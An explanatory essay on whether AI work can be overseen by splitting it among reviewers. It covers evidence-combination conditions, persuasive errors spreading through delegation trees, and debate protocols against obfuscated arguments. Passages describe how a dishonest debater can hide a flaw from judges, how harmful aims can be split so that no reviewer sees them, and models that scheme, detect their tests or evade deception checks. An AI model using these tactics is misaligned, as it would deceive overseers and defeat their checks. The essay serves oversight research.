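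Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, trace the problem to the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when European institutes built a system called RODOS to help governments respond to nuclear accidents. It joined separate models of how radioactive material is released, spreads and affects health. Smith and colleagues later worked with Warwickshire County Council on food poverty, where crop experts forecast harvests, supply-chain experts forecast what shops will stock and doctors estimate the effects of malnutrition.

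The models in RODOS ended up passing each other a single set of average forecasts, without any measure of uncertainty. Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, warn that this can lead to the wrong policy. An example from Dietrich and List shows how averages lose information. Three economists estimate a country's output per worker and its number of workers. Their average estimates are €103,000 and 30 million, which multiply to €3,090 billion. But if each economist first multiplies their own two estimates, the average of the results is about €3,016 billion, because the economist who expects the most workers also expects the lowest output per worker.

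For the forecasts to combine coherently, everyone must first agree on four things: which policies they are comparing, how to value the possible outcomes, how the parts of the system depend on each other, and which panel is the expert on which part. Smith and colleagues then add four conditions about evidence, which in plain words are:

- **Delegable.** The evidence that everyone shares, together with each panel's evidence on its own part, includes everything relevant that the system may use.
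- **Separately informed.** A panel's private evidence tells people about its own part only.
- **Cutting.** Other panels hold no further evidence that would change a panel's view of its own part.
- **Commonly separated.** Given only the shared evidence, learning the truth about one panel's part would not change what anyone should expect about another's.

The panels must also supply enough information to calculate a score for every policy. If these conditions hold, Smith and colleagues prove that the decision-maker can adopt each panel's beliefs and act as a single rational person would. The panels can also keep updating their forecasts separately without making their combined forecasts inconsistent.

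### Two correct forecasts and one flood

The conditions fail if two panels' forecasts depend on the same cause and nobody allows for it. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flooding, which can disrupt both food production and distribution.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious flood. Production and distribution each have an 80% chance of failing in a flood and a 5% chance otherwise. The production panel correctly forecasts a 12.5% chance of failure, and so does the distribution panel. If the decision-maker multiplies the two, the chance that both fail appears to be 1.6%. The correct calculation is

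0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.066

The real chance is 6.6%, about four times as high, although neither panel made a mistake. Barons and colleagues recommend giving flood risk to a separate panel, whose forecast the other two then use. Production and distribution experts would each say what happens with and without a flood, as the correct calculation requires.

Multiplying can also make a danger look too large. Smith and colleagues imagine a sample of 100 food items, in which half are contaminated and half would get past quality control. One panel sees only the contamination results and the other only the quality-control results. Both correctly arrive at 50%, and multiplying their figures suggests that 25% of the food is contaminated and reaches the public. Anyone who saw both sets of results would know that only five items were in both groups, so the right figure is about 5%.

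The same thing can happen when specialists check a clinical trial. A drug's side effect might make patients drop out and also reveal to doctors who is taking the drug, which could influence how they measure the outcome. The specialist on missing data and the specialist on measurement would each report a moderate concern, and someone has to notice that both come from the same side effect.

*Where the Bee Sucks* (2022) applies the framework to protecting pollinating insects and lists other applications in digital preservation and counter-terrorism. These applications show that people can build such systems in very different fields, but not that the resulting decisions were better.

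### Which conditions would a neural network meet?

Smith and colleagues were thinking of reactors and food supplies, so applying their conditions to neural networks is an extrapolation. Some of the conditions look fairly easy to meet. A developer can list the options, such as releasing a model, restricting it or retraining it, and decide how to weigh different kinds of harm. Researchers also know every connection in the network, whereas nobody has a complete map of the food system.

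Neural networks are also unusually easy to experiment on. Unlike with a harvest, a researcher can fix the inputs to a neuron exactly, measure its output, and repeat this as often as necessary. Smith and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about cause and effect, panels can keep their evidence separate by running controlled experiments like these on individual parts.

The panels would find it harder to agree on how the parts depend on each other. They would need quantities that mean the same thing to all of them, as flood risk does, but researchers still disagree about where one circuit ends and another begins. The decision-maker would also need to know what a component does for each pattern of inputs and how sure the reviewer is, which a short description of when the component becomes active would not provide. The small imitation models in Barnes's scheme come closest to providing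 this.

Reviewers would struggle to keep their evidence separate outside controlled experiments. Someone who explains a neuron that detects cars relies on other people's descriptions of the neurons that detect windows and wheels, so a mistake about the wheel neuron would carry over into the explanation of the car neuron. If one AI model writes all the descriptions, any weakness in that model could cause errors in every panel's report.

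A network seems least likely to meet the condition that its parts be independent, given what everyone already knows. Training adjusts all the weights together, using the same text and rewards. If those rewards favour work that only looks good, many components may develop related faults. Multiplying the components' separate fault probabilities would then greatly underestimate the chance that several are faulty at once. Developers could try the flood-risk remedy and ask one panel to estimate the probability that training rewarded the wrong thing. But each component's reviewer would then have to predict how the component would behave if it had, and nobody can infer that from a label such as "active when patients drop out".

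## When every piece looks sound and the whole is not

Bottom-up monitoring can fail even if every reviewer is competent and honest. Critics in AI safety have raised several objections to it, and answering one usually leaves the others unanswered. Some problems may not split into parts that people can handle. Persuasive mistakes may spread through a tree of delegated questions, and a long argument may contain a flaw that nobody can find. Experts may disagree about even the smallest piece, and parts that are sound individually may cause harm when they work together.

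### Problems that resist splitting

Critics' most general objection is that companies rarely manage to divide intellectual work neatly, and that a tree of people, or of AI models trained to imitate people, would probably do no better.

Suppose a business owner who knows little about law hires a lawyer to write a contract, and the lawyer has only a rough idea of what the business needs. Critics expect that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a better contract than the two of them together, even though businesses have had centuries and plenty of financial reasons to solve this problem. A specialist who reviews one part of an AI model's work is often in the lawyer's position.

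Engineering teams have similar trouble. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, but a person who knows only about lasers will look for a better laser. A problem with a chip may disappear once somebody realises that customers don't need what the specification demands. One engineer who has worked on many such teams thinks ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. The engineer expects that replacing them with a hundred people who each worked a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

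Critics also point to Ought's relay, in which programmers took ten-minute turns at a puzzle and usually failed. One participant remembered people repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. But the result is weaker evidence against delegation than it seems, because some people who were hopeful about delegation also expected it. One of them had predicted that ten minutes would be far too short for a hard puzzle, and would have been much more optimistic about half an hour.

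One reply is that plenty of work does split. Production lines divide manufacturing, markets let a baker buy flour without knowing how to farm, and mathematicians use theorems that other people proved. Large companies would hardly exist if extra employees added nothing. Critics accept most of this, although they note that a hundred employees also work a hundred times as many hours, and that one of them may be doing the hard part alone. But they argue that solving AI safety by delegation requires almost every problem along the way to split, because any one that doesn't could contain the crucial consideration. This is a strong argument against a plan to delegate everything, but a much weaker one against a developer who divides only the checks that divide well.

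Another reply is that organisations fail mainly because their members want different things. Employees want credit, departments want bigger budgets, and sellers hide defects. In most economic models of organisations, most of the inefficiency disappears if everybody has the same goal. Copies of one person or one model would have no careers to protect, so they might avoid the usual failures of a bureaucracy.

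Critics answer that people with the same goal still have to find out what the others know. During the COVID-19 pandemic, housemates in one shared house spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, but had to pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Most of the negotiation stopped. The housemates had trusted each other all along, but had lacked an easy way to see how much risk one person's plans created for everybody else.

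Even the critics recognise that copies of a model have an advantage over a company's employees, because developers can put a great deal of effort into one procedure for dividing work and then use it with every copy, while a company has to train its employees one by one. Researchers could test how much this matters by having a group of people practise one procedure for weeks, which Ought's relay players never did.

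### Errors that travel well

In a tree of delegated questions, each person reads the answers from below and decides what to pass upward. An urgent or memorable claim is more likely to be passed on than a dull one, whether or not it is true. Suppose someone near the bottom is asked to list the side effects of a heart drug, but instead writes that the manufacturer is hiding deaths and that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know. The next person up may feel irresponsible leaving that out.

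Such claims have many chances to appear in a large tree. As an invented example, suppose each person consults ten others and the tree has six levels below the top, so a million people work at the bottom. Of these, 10,000 make an ordinary mistake, which has a 10% chance of getting past each of the six people above. Another 100 make an unusually persuasive mistake, which has a 90% chance each time. On average, 0.01 ordinary mistakes and 53 persuasive ones will reach the top. Short answers would also have room for only some of the mistakes, so the few that the person at the top read would tend to be the most persuasive.

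This can happen even when everyone is honest. People tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without thinking about it, which makes the answers more convincing to the next reader.

The best remedy is probably to let people throughout the tree run experiments or look things up. A false claim that fails a test will go no further, however well written it is. It would also help to choose people who know about the problem and watch for it. Nobody has good evidence of how strong the effect would be, and real teams often outperform individuals despite facing the same pressure. The numbers in the example depend completely on the assumption that reviewers stop 90% of ordinary mistakes and only 10% of persuasive ones. If reviewers were equally strict with both, a deeper tree would catch more of the mistakes made at the bottom than a shallow one.

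Training can also select for persuasive errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses AI agents that carry out safety research and learn from human approval. Training discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones they miss. If reviewers report fewer errors, the work may have improved, or its flaws may have become harder to see.

The paper also warns that agents may make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might build a test of whether another model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aim) and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model could learn from the name that it is being tested. A reviewer who received only the code, without the filename, would find nothing wrong.

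### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate should offer some protection against persuasive errors, since an opponent has a strong incentive to point them out, but only if the opponent can find them. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes how an obfuscated argument can defeat even an opponent who knows its conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. The judges were lay people who had answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question incorrectly, so they could follow an argument but probably could not solve the problems themselves. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which a few steps were wrong and neither debater knew which.

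The idea is easiest to see with a very large number. RSA-2048 has 617 digits and is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody is known to have found them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime:

1. The debater divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor.
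2. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, and has to pick a range at random.
3. The debater divides that range in two and makes the same claim about each half.
4. After 20 rounds, the opponent has reached one of about a million possible ranges. Only one of them contains the smaller factor, and each is still far too large to search.

In the earlier debate about counting primes, the honest side always knew which half to challenge because it could count the primes in each half. Here it would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which one to challenge.

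Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust anyone who argues that way. Their physics debates worried them more. They give a general recipe for defending a wrong answer. The debater picks a claim that would support the answer if true, that an honest expert could plausibly make, and that has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these statements must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater defends each in the same way, and so on.

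In a version that uses formal logic, exactly one statement is false at every stage. Ten rounds produce 1,024 statements. An overseer who could check only 50 of them, chosen at random, would miss the false one 95% of the time.

If judges rejected every long argument that depends on every step, they could reject honest arguments too. The researchers wrote out less than half of an honest argument about one physics problem, and it already had about 30 points. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a point to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, just as an honest opponent would about an obfuscated argument. A judge who checks a few steps will find no errors in the honest argument and almost certainly none in the obfuscated one.

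This is a particular problem for specialists. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often justifiably be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a lay person could check step by step. Their confidence may rest on years of seeing which approaches work. A physicist may rightly distrust an argument because similar ones have usually failed, but be unable to demonstrate this to a judge who hasn't seen those earlier arguments.

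Amplification has the same weakness. If someone splits a question into subquestions that the model cannot really answer, the model may still give plausible answers, and nobody can tell the bad split from a good one without checking the whole tree.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have realistic computing power, judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check by picking steps at random, or robust enough that a few flaws would not change its conclusion. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

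### An opponent who is allowed to be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose giving the opponent an easier job. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. They call the debater who makes the argument the prover and the opponent the estimator. Leaving out some details of the scoring, a debate works like this:

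1. The prover splits a claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is, which also gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The rules compare these probabilities with the one the estimator gave for the original claim. If they are inconsistent, the prover wins points for having predicted the direction of the error and loses points for having predicted the wrong one.
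4. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the process repeats for that subclaim.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the prover wins or loses points depending on how the estimator's probability compares with the person's verdict.

Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither side knows which. According to the estimator, exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true, and the main claim has a probability of zero.

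The prover can pick a subclaim and bet that 90% is too low. It will win 0.1 points if the subclaim is true and lose 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. To profit, the prover would need to know something about where the flaw is, and then the argument would no longer be obfuscated.

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but the estimator says that exactly one is false. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. The prover wins only 0.1 points from a bet on one of them. If the estimator spreads the error in the same way at the next two levels, the prover wins only 0.001 points.

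Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's probability is wrong by at most ε, the chance that the main claim comes out wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number. When all ten subclaims must be true, ρ is 10. The paper's example of a more stable argument is that most studies of a drug show it works. If 66 out of 99 studies support the drug, at least 17 of them, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. An estimator who lies about the main claim must then be off by about 25 percentage points on at least one study.

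If the prover has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol would otherwise also have to accept false claims with arguments of the same form. The stability requirement limits how useful the protocol is, but the protection against false claims does not depend on it. In software, a programmer would have to support a large change with many overlapping tests. If the programmer instead submitted one huge function that was probably full of bugs, the estimator could give it a low probability of being correct without finding any of the bugs.

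### What the proof leaves open

The proof's guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the protocol could still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give developers a way to build it, because the procedure it uses needs access to the right answers. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, this factor is over a billion. The main theorem in an early version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake. The current version dates from July 2026.

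*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a shorter account of the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, and Barnes and Irving discussed it in the comments. Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability requirement rules out proofs and any other argument that needs every step to be right, and Barnes thought the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post.

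Barnes was more hopeful that obfuscated arguments might be rare, because the general recipe may not work for every false claim and honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed, and added that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. If so, the fairly encouraging results of recent debate experiments provide little evidence about obfuscation.

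Irving also explained that both debaters need to know roughly the same things. A much stronger prover could hide a flaw that the estimator did not know about. Two copies of one model would probably meet this condition, but a trusted older model checking a newer one might not.

Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument always exists if there is enough independent evidence at the bottom of the tree. But someone has to decide whether the evidence is independent, and reviewers who share an error may all get that wrong.

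### How many pieces does an overseer need to check?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that works for the same class of stable arguments. After the prover splits a claim and says which subclaims are true, the opponent can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to the ones that matter more, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

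Suppose the prover says 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If most of the papers do not support it, the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and the opponent has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. If the prover says only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single mistake could change the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. But the opponent can object to this fragility without checking any papers.

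When an argument is split over d levels, the opponent has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false answer in one debate. With three levels and ρ = 4, that minimum is 1 in 64. Over 300 debates, the chance of catching the false answer at least once rises to about 99%. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so people make at most 300 judgements. If every split had 99 parts, checking the whole three-level tree would take 970,299.

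The guarantee now holds for every question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that a protocol cannot reliably check such an argument with substantially fewer than ρᵈ judgements if its only information about human judgement comes from asking people questions. To do better, researchers would have to know something about how people reach their verdicts, or relax some other assumption.

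The protocol's most useful feature for overseers may be that the opponent doesn't need to know which pieces are wrong, only how they support the conclusion. The weakest-link rule that Ought used is as sensitive as possible, because it rejects a claim if any step fails. That suits mathematics, where a computer can check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could handle proofs that way and leave less exact claims to debate.

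### Pieces on which experts disagree

These proofs all assume that the person at the bottom of the tree gives the right answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this is unrealistic for much of AI safety research. A judgement can be easy even when nobody can define exactly what makes it right, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but some judgements are hard because people tend to make the same mistakes about them.

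The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. Consulting more of those physicists would not have corrected the mistake, even if each question had been small. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected it. Developers of a very capable AI model may not have the chance to correct their mistake if they discover that the model is dangerous only after releasing it.

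Splitting may not help even when it meets the paper's condition that each piece be easier to judge than the whole. Suppose an expert would judge the whole correctly 60% of the time and each of five pieces correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the verdict is right only when all five judgements are right, it will be right 33% of the time, and the expert would need about 90% accuracy on each piece to match the original 60%. But if the verdict is right whenever at least three of the five judgements are right, it will be right 94% of the time. So the benefit of splitting depends on how easy the pieces are and how sensitive the conclusion is to a single mistake.

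Dividing work into small pieces can also deprive reviewers of the knowledge they need to judge it well. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a discussion of whether AI can safely learn to accept human correction, argues that an overseer who learns only from small pieces will become too literal, lacking a common-sense understanding of language and independent judgement about what a user wants. For example, a reviewer who sees only one sentence from a letter about a drug's side effects can check whether it is accurate, but would need to know about the patient and read the rest of the letter to judge whether it will frighten them into stopping treatment.

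The same discussion suggests a partial answer, that a sufficiently capable overseer could learn what it lacks from outside sources, including human experts. For human reviewers, this would mean being able to ask about anything beyond their own piece, which would improve their judgements but make the work less divided.

### When the harm is in the combination

Banks in the United States must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and it is a crime to split up a deposit to avoid the report. Suppose someone splits $45,000 in cash into five deposits of $9,000 and makes each at a different bank on the same day. Each bank clerk sees a deposit below the limit and correctly concludes that it does not need a report. More careful clerks would do no better, because each sees only one deposit. Someone who saw all five together would easily notice the pattern.

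A harmful aim could similarly be spread across the parts of an AI system, as in ARC's example of checking neurons for deception, or across a group of well-meaning people. If hundreds of people each solve a small mathematical problem for a project, they may all know too little to see that it is dangerous.

Supporters of delegation reply that harmful aims appear because something rewards them. If developers start with weak assistants that have no such aims, and combine them in a way that does not reward harmful aims, the combination should not acquire any. This is more plausible than the claim that harmless parts always make a harmless whole, which supporters say they never assumed, but it is hard to verify. Persuasive errors can spread through a tree even if nobody rewards them on purpose, so someone has to examine how the system combines the pieces as well as the pieces themselves.

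Barnes and Christiano encountered a simpler version of the problem in their debates. Some dishonest debaters made only true statements that were misleading together. The honest debater had to pick one statement to challenge, but none was false. The solution was to add a question to every round about which answer was better, given all the statements so far, so that the honest debater could challenge the overall impression.

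Someone who reviewed a whole clinical trial could ask the same kind of question. Suppose an AI model's assessment says that the drug lowered blood pressure and that no patients died during treatment. Both statements could be true even if six patients died the week after treatment ended. If two specialists each checked one statement, both would approve. A third reviewer who had to decide whether the two statements together showed that the drug was safe might ask what happened after treatment. A question about the whole conversation might also have helped in the failed test of deception detection, where the model had replaced the original question with others about gardening.

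A reviewer of the whole can also look for assumptions that several pieces share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that an overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if no single piece of evidence is. As an invented example, suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and they run ten experiments. Each is certain to give a reassuring result if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of giving one if it is. If all ten results are reassuring and the experiments are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 0.1%.

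Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten experiments rely on the same mistaken theory and would give reassuring results whatever the model was like. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 17%. Even if the reviewers reported every result accurately, somebody still has to notice that the experiments all depend on one theory. The paper suggests that researchers could borrow methods from safety engineering, such as diagrams that map how uncertainties in the evidence are connected.

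The work is divided because no one can read all of it, so nobody can review the whole that way either. In the banking example, an investigator would need only the name, date and amount of each deposit. Reviewers of an AI model's work could likewise record a few facts about each piece, such as what it assumes and which conclusion it supports. But the record may leave out the fact that matters. If the depositor had used five different names, the investigator's list would have shown nothing unusual.

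An AI agent could instead condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time to read. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes testing these results by checking whether another agent can use them to predict the original findings. That would be a reasonable test of whether the condensed version was informative in general, but it might not reveal that the first agent had left out a rare but important exception.

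Even with a perfect summary, someone reviewing the whole would be no better than anyone else at finding the one false statement among 1,024. But they could see that the conclusion depended on every statement being true, and refuse to rely on it.
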